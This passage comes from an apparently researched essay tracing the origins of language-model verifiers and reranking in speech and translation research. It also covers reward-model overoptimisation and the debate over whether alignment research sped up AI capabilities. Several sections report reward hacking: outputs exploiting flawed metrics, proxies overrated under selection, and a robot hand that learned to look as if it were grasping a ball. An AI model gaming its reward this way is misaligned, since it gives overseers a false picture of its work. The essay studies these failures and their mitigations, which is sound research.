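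They then counted such errors. The table shows the share of numbers that were wrong, after a manual check to exclude false alarms such as "15:00" for "3 pm". It also shows how well people's names matched those in a reference translation, as an F-measure. chrF++ is an older metric based mainly on shared character sequences.

| Metric used to choose | Wrong numbers | Matching names, into English | Matching names, into German |
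|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6% | 62.4% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 65.3% | 54.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 58.2% | 53.3% |

Beam search matched more names than any of these (71.6% and 70.0%), so part of the loss comes from random sampling. The differences between rows come from the metrics, since all four were used to choose from samples of the same translation models. The newer version of COMET led to the most mistakes.

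These results are compatible with a 2021 test in which COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers, because the two translations in that test were otherwise identical. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and COMET gives a wrong number too little weight compared with the other differences. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial examples of these errors, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

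An evaluation with COMET would miss many of these errors, because the system chose the translations for their high COMET scores. Any competition that ranks entries by a metric has this problem if entrants can use the same metric to select their outputs. An entry can then rise in the ranking without producing better translations.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

The translation studies showed that selection can go wrong, but they didn't measure how the damage depends on the amount of selection and the quality of the scorer. Gao and colleagues measured this for reward models. Measuring true quality at many levels of selection would have required too many human judgments, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. For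 each prompt, the system drew n answers and returned the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold model then scored that answer.

They measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the returned answers are than they were before selection. If an answer scores higher than a share u of all possible answers, selection makes it n × u^(n − 1) times as probable, because all the other n − 1 samples must score lower. The average value of log u for the winner is −1/n, so

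KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With d for the square root of KL, the gold score R of the returned answers closely follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the improvement over a single sample, and α and β depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at d = α / β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the formula gives improvements of 0.90 with 10 samples and 1.18 with 100. The improvement peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples, falls to 1.16 with 60,000, and reaches zero at about 200 billion. Best-of-N overoptimises slowly because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

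Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested how well it predicted results for up to 60,000. They also found that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which raises the peak. More training comparisons helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

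Training a generator by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores gave a similar rise and fall, with a different formula:

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty during training, a common safeguard, didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL. It had about the same effect as stopping training early.

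Normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, since the winner's quality would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep favouring length after extra length stops helping. The flawed scores in translation also did the most harm on unusual candidates, such as empty sentences.

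Translation researchers therefore already knew that harder optimisation could lower quality. The new contribution was a formula for the whole curve, which held for amounts of selection outside the original data and related the decline in quality to the scorer's size. The experiment's main weakness is that it measures quality with a gold model instead of a person. The scorer and the gold model both use the GPT-3 architecture, and any error they share counts as quality. The experiment also leaves out the difference between the labels people give and what they want.

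Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, addressed the effect of training data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. They derived a limit on the possible improvement from M comparisons, which is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and KL)

To test this, they trained proxies on between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but more data has sharply diminishing returns under either curve. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

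In their theory, the amount of selection should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since the KL of best-of-N is about log N − 1, the number of samples worth drawing would grow at most roughly in proportion to M. The theory assumes the best possible proxy, which gives each answer its expected quality given the comparisons. Choosing an answer with a higher score from such a proxy never lowers the expected quality, so the theory describes a ceiling rather than a decline. A decline therefore means that the proxy overrates some answers by more than its data justify.

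### When an imperfect reranker is good enough

In *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024) asked when a flawed reranker can still drive the error rate to zero as the list grows. They compared sampling to sending a message several times over a noisy line, so that the receiver can recover it even if some copies arrive damaged. Their theory treats every answer as either acceptable or unacceptable. If each of N samples is independently unacceptable with probability ε, a perfect reranker fails with probability ε^N, as the coverage formula implies, and a random choice fails with probability ε.

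Their main model of an imperfect reranker is the Mallows model. The probability that the reranker chooses the second-best candidate is q times the probability that it chooses the best, the probability for the third-best is q times that for the second, and so on. A perfect reranker has q = 0, and a random one has q = 1. For values in between,

error = ((q + (1 − q)ε)^N − q^N) / (1 − q^N)

If ε is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the error is 30% with one sample, 23% with two and 1.2% with ten. For any q below 1, the error falls exponentially toward zero as the number of samples grows.

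A reranker that is better than random may still not eliminate errors, however long the list is. If the probability of choosing a candidate falls linearly from the top of the true ranking to the bottom, the error settles near ε², or 9% in this example, because the reranker's mistakes spread over the whole list as it grows. Under the Mallows model, they stay among the top few places, which in a long list almost always hold acceptable answers.

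Farinhas and colleagues proved that the error also goes to zero, though more slowly, if the probability falls as a suitable power of the rank. The results still hold when some questions are harder than others, as long as the generator has some chance of producing an acceptable answer to each.

These results don't conflict with overoptimisation, because all the rerankers in them are less likely to choose a worse candidate than a better one. The scorer that is fooled by one wrong answer in 1,000 doesn't meet this condition. It ranks such an answer first whenever one is on the list, no matter how many right answers are there, so its error rate approaches 100% as the list grows. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to tell whether a real reranker fits their models.

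They tested the theory by fitting its curves to one set of problems and comparing them with failure rates on another. For code, they used 400 short Python problems, half for fitting and half for testing. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 200 programs for each problem, and the system chose one by running them and taking a majority vote on the results. A program was unacceptable if it failed any of three test cases. For translation, a 13-billion-parameter model translated about 3,000 English sentences on COVID-19 into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, producing 50 versions of each. The system chose one either by MBR decoding with a version of COMET or by using a quality-estimation model.

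The curves fitted reasonably well in both tests, and the fitted values favoured the slower, power-law decline over the Mallows model. But a good fit up to 50 or 200 samples can't show that the error would keep falling to zero. Failures also become rare on long lists, which makes their rate hard to measure.

MBR decoding failed less often than quality estimation in the translation test, but the comparison was biased towards MBR. Farinhas and colleagues could not afford human ratings, so they counted a translation as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85 on COMET. The same version of COMET had chosen the MBR translations. If that version shares earlier versions' weakness with numbers, a medical sentence with the wrong dose could count as acceptable.

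### Reducing the harm

One precaution is to evaluate the outputs with a metric that was not used to choose them, as Bertsch and colleagues did. The second metric may still miss the same errors as the first, so it helps to also check directly for known errors, for example by counting wrong numbers.

Human evaluation is a stronger test. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study by Freitag and colleagues in which people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding with BLEURT, another neural metric, over those from beam search. Neural metrics can therefore bring real improvements despite their flaws. But people also make mistakes that a system can learn to exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

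Combining several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the system in the 1,000-sample example used two scorers and ranked each answer by the lower of its two scores. If each scorer overrates one answer in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both overrate only one answer in a million, and accuracy with 1,000 samples rises from 37% to 99.9%. If both scorers overrate the same answers, accuracy stays at 37%. Scorers trained on the same comparisons probably fall in between. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles of reward models among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. The title of one study they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for overoptimisation.

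Developers can also collect new labels as the generator changes and retrain the reward model on them. If they divide reinforcement learning into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each, the 2022 formula predicts an extra improvement of β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Drawing fewer samples is the cheapest precaution, but it gives up some of the improvement. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, proposed to keep the long list and distrust answers that differ greatly from the rest. Their method returns the answer y with the highest value of

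reward of y + β × average similarity of y to all N samples

The second term, average similarity, is what MBR decoding maximises. With β = 0 the method is best-of-N, and with a very large β it is MBR decoding. Suppose an odd answer has a reward of 3.0 and an average similarity of 0.2, while a typical one has a reward of 2.5 and a similarity of 0.8. Best-of-N returns the odd answer, but the new method returns the typical one if β is above 0.83.

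Jinnai and colleagues measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning. They also tried a KL penalty, but in most cases it was no better than plain best-of-N. A KL penalty depends on exact wording, so it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated answers. The similarity term raises the score of each because the other is close in meaning.

The tests used prompts from two collections of requests to AI assistants, with up to 128 answers to each. The reward models used to choose among them were fairly inaccurate, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the separate model that judged the results. The combined method did better than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in a wide range of settings. But its similarity term favours typical answers on the assumption that they are safer than unusual ones, so, like a majority vote, it also favours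 a mistake that most samples share.

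## Tracing what was inherited and what was reinvented

Most parts of the verifier method have an older counterpart in speech recognition or translation, but that doesn't show that anyone learned them from the older work. A team that has sampled a hundred solutions must pick one, and scoring each is an obvious way to choose. Evidence that they did learn from the older work has to come from their citations, their earlier projects and the terms they used.

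### What each kind of evidence is worth

A citation is good evidence that a method was inherited when authors cite the earlier paper for that method. If they cite it for something else, the citation shows only that they knew of the paper.

A missing citation is weaker evidence, and its weight depends on the habits of the field. Suppose that a share c of the authors who know an older method would cite it. Authors who don't know the method never cite it, so a missing citation multiplies the odds that they didn't know it by

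1 / (1 − c)

If researchers who know a method cite it 90% of the time, a missing citation turns even odds into 10 to 1 that they didn't know it. If they cite it only 20% of the time, the odds become just 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%, so the missing citation is weak evidence.

Someone who worked in both fields could have carried an idea from one to the other, but may not have worked on the part of the later project that used it. The case for inheritance is stronger if the person did the same thing in both fields.

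Shared terms are stronger evidence of inheritance when they are arbitrary. Two groups could independently choose the word "score", but they are unlikely to choose the same odd letter for a variable by chance. Different terms are weak evidence of reinvention, because authors often rename what they borrow.

### The reference lists

Three papers from 2020 and 2021 describe training language models to choose among candidates, and their reference lists are the natural place to start. MBR-Exec, which runs sampled programs and compares their outputs, is a useful comparison because Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) state where it came from in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*.

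| Paper | Works cited | Oldest | Over ten years older than the paper | Cited work on choosing among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues, 2020 | 24 | 1994 | 3 | none |
| Shen and colleagues, 2021 | 37 | 1964 | 4 | earlier solvers of mathematics problems |
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | 29 | 2014 | 0 | the two papers above |
| Shi and colleagues, 2022 | over 40 | 1977 | 6 | MBR decoding in speech, translation and parsing |

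Cobbe and colleagues name only the story ranker of Nichols and colleagues and the expression ranker of Shen and colleagues as similar to verification. They describe the expression ranker as concurrent work with "many fundamental similarities" to their own, but list three differences. Their own solutions are in ordinary sentences, they show that verifiers benefit more from extra data than fine-tuning does, and they keep the generator and verifier in separate networks to prevent overfitting.

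"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" does not credit its reranking to earlier work in speech recognition or machine translation. It does cite the 2014 paper by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, which reranked lists of 1,000 translations, but it cites that paper for the recurrent networks that others had used to solve math problems.

Nothing on their list is more than seven years old. It includes no work from before 2014, so the absence of the older reranking literature is little evidence of whether they knew it.

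The verifier paper's 29 references also omit a closer relative, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex from July of the same year. Mark Chen, Heewoo Jun and Jerry Tworek co-wrote both papers, so they certainly knew of it. The Codex paper chose among sampled programs by their average log probability per token, a rule that Shi and colleagues later took from it as a baseline. The verifier team may have thought this rule too different to cite because it needs no trained scorer, but the omission shows that a missing citation doesn't imply ignorance.

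The absence is more telling in the other two papers, which do cite older work where it seemed relevant. Nichols and colleagues cite a 1994 paper on word-count language models by Hermann Ney and others, a 2003 paper by Tillmann and Ney on beam search for translation, and Mikolov for recurrent language models. Ney and Mikolov had both used a better language model to choose among a recogniser's candidates, but the cited papers are about other things.

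Their reasons for using a ranker are close to those that Chow and Schwartz gave in 1989. They argue that a ranker is a practical compromise between searching all possible sentences, which is impossible, and taking a single sample, which is often poor. The computation it needs depends on the number of candidates. Unlike beam search, it scores whole sentences instead of fragments, and it can use knowledge that the generator lacks. They present these reasons as a response to beam search's tendency to produce dull and repetitive text in storytelling. The argument reads as if they worked it out independently, although people who had once heard of N-best reranking might have written the same paragraph.

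Shen and colleagues trace computer programs that solve mathematics problems back to 1964, but they give no history for ranking. They end by proposing to try "the generation and ranking framework" on summarisation and translation. Translation researchers had been generating and ranking candidates since the early 2000s, though Shen and colleagues may have meant only their own scheme, in which one network learns both to generate and to rank.

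Earlier research on mathematics problems is another possible source of the verifier. In 2014, Kushman and colleagues trained a classifier to choose a template for each problem's equations. A year later, Roy and Roth built candidate expressions piece by piece and trained a scoring function to guide the search. Cobbe and colleagues cite both papers, but only for their collections of problems. The verifier may therefore derive partly from this research, independently of speech recognition and translation.

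### How seldom language papers cite older work

The size of c matters here, and two studies summarised by Bertsch and colleagues suggest that it has been falling. One of them, *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers* (Bollmann and Elliott, 2020), studied the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language technology, and found that the average age of cited papers fell significantly between 2010 and 2019.

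Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to the whole archive in *Forgotten Knowledge*. They counted a cited paper as old if it was more than ten years older than the paper citing it. The share of citations to old papers rose briefly in the mid-2010s, then fell to its lowest recorded level in 2021, the year of the verifier paper and *Generate & Rank*. They called this "citational amnesia" and mentioned two possible causes, the move to neural methods and the growth of new research areas.

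Neither study measures c directly. Authors might cite fewer old papers because they know fewer of them or have more new ones to cite. Some old methods also become so familiar that nobody cites them, and N-best reranking had been in a standard textbook since at least the 2007 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Still, when a field rarely cites old work, there is little reason to read much into one more missing citation.

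### Two consensus methods a month apart

The clearest cases of inheritance and reinvention both date from the spring of 2022. The inherited case is MBR-Exec, which Shi and colleagues presented in April as an application of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Their six oldest references all concern that method. They range from a 1977 statistics textbook to Tromble and colleagues' 2008 lattice method, and include Goel and Byrne's 2000 work on speech. Shi had also co-written a 2019 paper that used MBR decoding for parsing.

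Their notation also comes from machine translation. Their general formula uses F for the input and E for the output, the letters for French and English in IBM's translation papers, although the inputs in their experiments are English descriptions and the outputs are programs. They use the terms "hypothesis space" and "evidence space" in the same sense as Tromble and colleagues. They also cite Goel and Byrne's speech paper among works on machine translation, so they may have known the speech research mainly through later translation papers.

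A month earlier, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had arrived at a consensus rule without using expected loss. They start from the observation that people grow more confident in an answer when several ways of thinking lead to it, and they cite psychologists on human reasoning. They derive the vote by adding up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in the same answer.

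A 2023 revision of the self-consistency paper lists MBR decoding alongside temperature sampling as a way to generate text from a language model. It also cites Shi and colleagues, who in turn cite self-consistency, but as a prompting technique. Neither paper points out that voting on answers is MBR decoding with exact matching. Bertsch and colleagues made this connection in 2023.

Two details suggest that Wang and colleagues worked without the older theory. They tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole solution, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 59.9%. The theory gives a reason to expect trouble. Among random samples, such weights count each probability twice, so the total for an answer estimates roughly

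sum of P(y)² over the solutions y with that answer

when the quantity of interest is the sum of P(y). A few highly probable solutions can then outweigh many others that agree. The paper instead points out that the weights become nearly equal after a correction for length, which explains why the corrected version scored 74.1%, almost the same as a plain vote.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" says that its method could extend to open-ended text if someone defined a good measure of agreement between two outputs. Kumar and Byrne had used such measures for translation in 2004, and Jain and colleagues extended the method to open-ended text from language models in 2023.

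### How minimum Bayes risk lost its name

Self-consistency wasn't the only method to arrive at the same rule under another name. In 2018 Kobayashi proposed Post-Ensemble, which combines several summarising systems. Each system writes a summary, a program measures how similar every pair is, and the summary with the highest average similarity wins. Kobayashi described this as kernel density estimation, a statistical method that estimates how crowded the region around a point x is from n samples:

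density at x = (1/n) × sum of K(x, x_i) over the samples

K measures closeness. If K is the gain function, its average is the quantity that MBR decoding maximises. The new description had some value because it let Kobayashi take bounds on the approximation error from the density estimation literature.

Borgeaud and Emerson arrived at the rule from voting theory in 2020. In range voting, every voter scores every candidate, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If the sampled outputs are both the voters and the candidates, and each voter's score is its similarity to the candidate, range voting is the same as MBR decoding.

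Bertsch and colleagues also tried to measure the decline of the old name. They searched the ACL Anthology for several phrases related to MBR and plotted the percentage of papers mentioning them each year from 2000 to 2022. They date the peak to around 2009 in the text but to the mid-2010s in the graph's caption. Both dates imply a decline since then.

The count has limits even with the right date. The archive grew quickly, so the percentage could fall while the number of papers stayed steady. The count also leaves out the largest speech conferences, which publish elsewhere. And a search for the name misses Post-Ensemble and self-consistency, an example of what Bertsch and colleagues call terminology drift. They suggest this drift as a further cause of citational amnesia, because a researcher who searches for the new name won't find the old papers. In their view, "self-consistency" has become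 a general name for MBR methods applied to large language models.

Van Dyke argued in 1992 that new terms appear more often in fields where novelty is prized, and that computer scientists form most of their terms from ordinary words, often through a comparison with something physical or human. "Self-consistency" and "verifier" both fit this description. Outsiders can't tell from the name what a "minimum Bayes risk decoder" does, whereas a "verifier" sounds as if it verifies.

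Speech researchers borrowed the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss from Bayesian decision theory, which Bertsch and colleagues trace back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Researchers applied the rule to parsing in 1996 and to N-best lists in speech recognition in 1997, and it was later reinvented as self-consistency.

### People who worked in both fields

Quoc Le has the longest record of work on choosing among finished outputs. In 2014 he, Sutskever and Vinyals reranked translations. In 2020 he co-wrote *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, which used "sample-and-rank", a method of sampling several replies and returning the most probable one. In 2022 he co-wrote the self-consistency paper, which treats sample-and-rank as a competing method.

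The same paper discusses the OpenAI verifier under the heading of re-ranking. Wang and colleagues put "verifier" in quotation marks and say it serves "to re-rank generated solutions". So at least one group of language-model researchers saw the verifier as a reranker within about a year of its publication.

Ilya Sutskever links the two fields inside OpenAI. He was its chief scientist when the verifier paper appeared, seven years after his experiments with translation lists. Cobbe and colleagues neither list him as an author nor thank him, so he may have had no part in it. But he co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which is about scoring individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* compares its reward models by how often each picks a correct solution out of 500, much as speech researchers compare rerankers on a fixed set of lists.

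The verifier paper has an author with a background in translation. Łukasz Kaiser was among the inventors of the transformer, which he and his colleagues first tested on translation in 2017. A year earlier he had co-written *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, whose system scored translations by their log probability, with adjustments for length and for how much of the source sentence they covered. His co-authors on that paper included Le and Wolfgang Macherey, who had worked on both minimum error rate training and MBR decoding for lattices. Kaiser and Le therefore had ready access to the older methods, but no record shows that either of them drew on these methods for the later papers. Le and his co-authors did not describe self-consistency as MBR decoding, even though Le had worked with Macherey on the 2016 paper.

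Dario Amodei's connection is weaker. He co-wrote *Deep Speech 2* (2015), on Baidu's speech recogniser. The recogniser's score added a weighted language-model term and a weighted word count to the network's log probability, much like Och and Ney's sum for translation. But the recogniser used this score during the search, not to rerank a finished list. Amodei later co-wrote the paper on GPT-3, the model the first verifiers started from, but he had left OpenAI by the time the verifier paper appeared.

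Qun Liu, the last author of *Generate & Rank*, had spent much of his career on machine translation and co-wrote *genCNN*, which rescored lists of 1,000 translations in 2015. It is therefore hard to believe that the team had never heard of reranking. This supports the milder reading of the paper's plan to try its framework on translation.

The links between the newer papers are much better documented, through citations, acknowledgements and shared authorship. Leo Gao co-wrote the 2020 story paper, and Cobbe and colleagues cite it and thank him for feedback. In 2022 he wrote the study of reward-model overoptimisation with Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, who had both co-written the verifier paper. The documented links go back only to 2020, because the story paper cites no source for its ranker.

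Researchers' careers can also explain who noticed the connections to older work. Graham Neubig, who had surveyed tuning methods for statistical translation, helped identify self-consistency as a form of MBR decoding.

### A verdict on each idea

Language-model research probably took its measure of coverage from work on programming. Cobbe and colleagues call it test@N and cite no source. The Codex paper calls the same quantity pass@k and takes it from a 2019 study of programs written from pseudocode. Shi and colleagues then combined the reranking and programming terms, reporting an expected Pass@K under the heading "Oracle Performance". The measure is so simple that anyone who samples many answers is likely to think of it.

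The best clue to whether training on a system's own errors was inherited or reinvented is how each group got realistic mistakes from a generator that had already learned the training problems. Collins and Koo, and later Roark and colleagues, split the training data. Cobbe and colleagues instead stopped training the generator after two passes, and Shen and colleagues altered correct expressions and kept generating new candidates. Neither Cobbe's nor Shen's paper mentions splitting the data. People who had learned the method from the parsing or speech papers would probably have known about splitting, although they might still have preferred another remedy.

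Scoring the steps of an argument has a partial precedent in beam search, which scores unfinished sentences, and in confusion networks, which give a probability for each word. But Cobbe and colleagues describe their verifier's running prediction as a "value function", the reinforcement learning term for the expected future reward from a given point. This suggests that the idea of predicting the outcome partway through came from reinforcement learning instead.

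Labels for whether each step is sound seem to be new. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) credits the development of step-level reward models to research on mathematical reasoning, including Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. A survey of recent models might overlook an older precedent, but there is also a practical reason to think these labels are new. A mathematical solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a transcript cannot do because it contains no argument. *Let's Verify Step by Step* shows that this affects training. A scorer for whole solutions learned better when a large step-level model supplied its labels than when a program checked only the final answer, because the large model could reject correct answers reached through bad reasoning.

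Written reasoning came from research on mathematics problems. One dataset that Cobbe and colleagues discuss, from 2017, pairs algebra problems with written explanations. Verifiers that write out a check before giving a score go further, and they have no precedent in the older rerankers, which returned only a number. This approach could not be useful until language models could write sensible checks.

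| Idea | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage selection | Undetermined, but probably inherited | The citations stop in 2020. Le, Sutskever and Qun Liu had all reranked translations, and the method was in a standard textbook. |
| Oracle measurement | Reinvented | Language-model researchers took pass@k from work on programming. Shi and colleagues connected it to the older term in 2022. |
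| Training on own errors | Probably reinvented | The papers cite no earlier reranker of this kind and solve its main difficulty differently. Qun Liu's career leaves some doubt. |
| Consensus choice | Inherited in MBR-Exec, reinvented in self-consistency | Shi and colleagues cite the older work and use its notation. Wang and colleagues derive the vote from another starting point. |
| Step-level scoring | New | Speech and translation had scores for partial outputs but no labels for sound reasoning. The idea of predicting the outcome partway through has a source in reinforcement learning. |
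| Written reasoning | New to reranking | Older rerankers returned only a number. Written solutions came from research on mathematics problems. |

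## What the older work implies for crediting alignment research

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One argument for crediting alignment research with them is that alignment researchers developed verifiers, and that verifiers led to reasoning models by showing that a language model solves more problems when it spends more computation on each one. People who think AI is advancing too fast can accept both premises and blame alignment research for improving capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, whether or not they do what people want.

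If speech and translation researchers already had most of the method, or other groups were about to develop it, alignment research made less difference than either version implies.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a generator to write answers that score highly with a reward model trained on people's choices. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought someone should get this basic method working first, because more ambitious alignment methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also have to learn from expensive human judgments.

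He denied that RLHF had sped up AI much, arguing that other techniques worked nearly as well and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and that it put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten.

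Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up RLHF by then, and it employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that the public had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

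Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than they first seemed to. Habryka was counting $10 billion of extra investment out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%, which matches the increase Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano thought withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated the effect of the extra investment at eight to sixteen weeks. The rest of the disagreement was largely about whether training on good example conversations would have worked as well as RLHF.

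In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues more broadly that alignment researchers at those two companies and Anthropic played a major role in advancing capabilities, first by scaling up language models and then by adding RLHF. He isn't confident that this was bad for the world, but he objects that people who said they were making AI safer often did the opposite, and that their colleagues accepted weak excuses for it. He sides with Habryka on RLHF and cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger.

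Both essays are about RLHF and language models in general, so neither settles the case of verifiers.

### Did verifiers come from alignment research?

Cobbe and colleagues argue for verifiers on performance grounds. They estimated that even their largest model would need at least 100 times more training data to solve 80% of the GSM8K problems by fine-tuning alone, so they looked for a method that improves faster with scale. They expected verification to help because checking a solution is easier than writing one. Their closest remark to a safety reason is that people can interpret solutions written in ordinary sentences more easily than bare expressions.

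The case for crediting alignment research is stronger if it rests on the people involved, especially Jacob Hilton and John Schulman. Ngo describes Hilton as motivated by alignment, and Schulman as sympathetic to safety but mainly a reinforcement learning researcher. Both of them, along with four of their coauthors on the verifier paper, also worked on WebGPT, a language model that looks up information online. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project because a model that can look things up will be more honest. The verifier paper could easily have made a similar argument for verifiers, but it doesn't.

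Step-level supervision has a much clearer connection to alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF and debate at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. It cites a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, *Supervise process, not outcomes*, for this argument.

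*Let's Verify Step by Step* also reports a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers lose by using a safer method, which gives them a reason not to use it. Here the safer method, process supervision, did better. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote. But the experiments measure only accuracy. Lightman and colleagues didn't use either model to train a generator, so they couldn't test whether process supervision makes one behave more safely.

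The first premise is about half right, because the original verifier came from a capabilities project with some safety-minded authors, while step-level supervision was partly an alignment project.

### Did verifiers lead to reasoning models?

Learned verifiers could have contributed to reasoning models by supplying training rewards. But in 2025 DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with rewards from programs that check final answers. It avoided learned reward models because the model being trained might exploit their errors. OpenAI has published few details about the training of o1, its first reasoning model, so learned verifiers may have mattered more there. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 includes Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Hunter Lightman, who had all worked on verifiers. They could have brought the method to o1, but people also change methods when they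 change projects.

The other possible contribution is showing that extra computation improves results. Five months after the verifier paper, Wang and colleagues showed the same thing with self-consistency, which uses a majority vote and no verifier. Their result wasn't independent, since they knew of the verifier and tested their method on GSM8K. Still, voting is so simple that it would probably have appeared soon anyway, and it accounted for most of the improvement in the tests of Uesato and colleagues.

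### Four things to credit

"Credit for verifiers" can mean credit for having the idea, showing that it works on reasoning, getting developers to use it, or improving it later. The older work affects each differently.

The verifier team's claim to credit is weakest for the idea itself. Chow and Schwartz had a second model choose among complete candidates in 1989, and Collins trained such a model on a parser's own mistakes in 2000. Even if the verifier team thought of both ideas independently, which would be to their credit as researchers, the ideas would have existed without them.

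Having an idea may also be a small part of the work. Ngo mentions that Janus, an independent researcher, knew language models do better when prompted to reason in steps over a year before this became mainstream. As he understands it, Janus didn't publicise this for fear of speeding up capabilities. In the comments on Ngo's essay, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalls that the group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in at a retreat in early 2023. They wrote nothing about it, for the same reason, and got "~zero credit for steps not taken". Other people developed both ideas anyway. Another commenter guesses that thinking of an idea is a relatively small part of what makes a capabilities advance difficult, though a third objects that this is true only because most ideas turn out to be bad.

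The 2021 paper's best claim to credit is showing that verifiers work on reasoning. Nobody in speech or translation had trained a model to judge written solutions to mathematics problems, and the existing problem collections were poorly suited to it. Some were very small, others had only equations or final answers, and in one of the larger ones about 30% of the problems had inconsistencies. Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, in which they estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors, and released it, so other researchers could use it to test methods unrelated to verifiers. This work took effort and money, and the older literature contains no substitute for it. But the paper's stated aim was performance, so alignment research can claim this credit only through some of the paper's authors.

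Alignment research has little to do with adoption. Companies use a method that makes their products more accurate, whatever its inventors intended, as they did with reranking in translation. The "negative alignment tax" depends on this, because if process supervision spreads because it improves accuracy, developers with no interest in safety will adopt it too.

### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools and enough people working on a problem, several of them are likely to find the answer. He thought even discoveries with a single discoverer often fit this pattern, because other scientists drop their own attempts when they see the result in print. On this account, removing any one discoverer would usually delay the discovery only briefly.

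Verifiers seem to fit. Within a year, three groups trained language models to choose among candidates, and at about the same time a fourth, at Facebook, trained a transformer to rerank translations. But these cases are not all independent, since Cobbe and colleagues knew of the story ranker and may have got part of the idea from it. *Generate & Rank* is better evidence, because its system was already working on mathematics problems when the verifier paper came out. That system chose among arithmetic expressions, though, and other researchers might have taken some time to extend the idea to written solutions.

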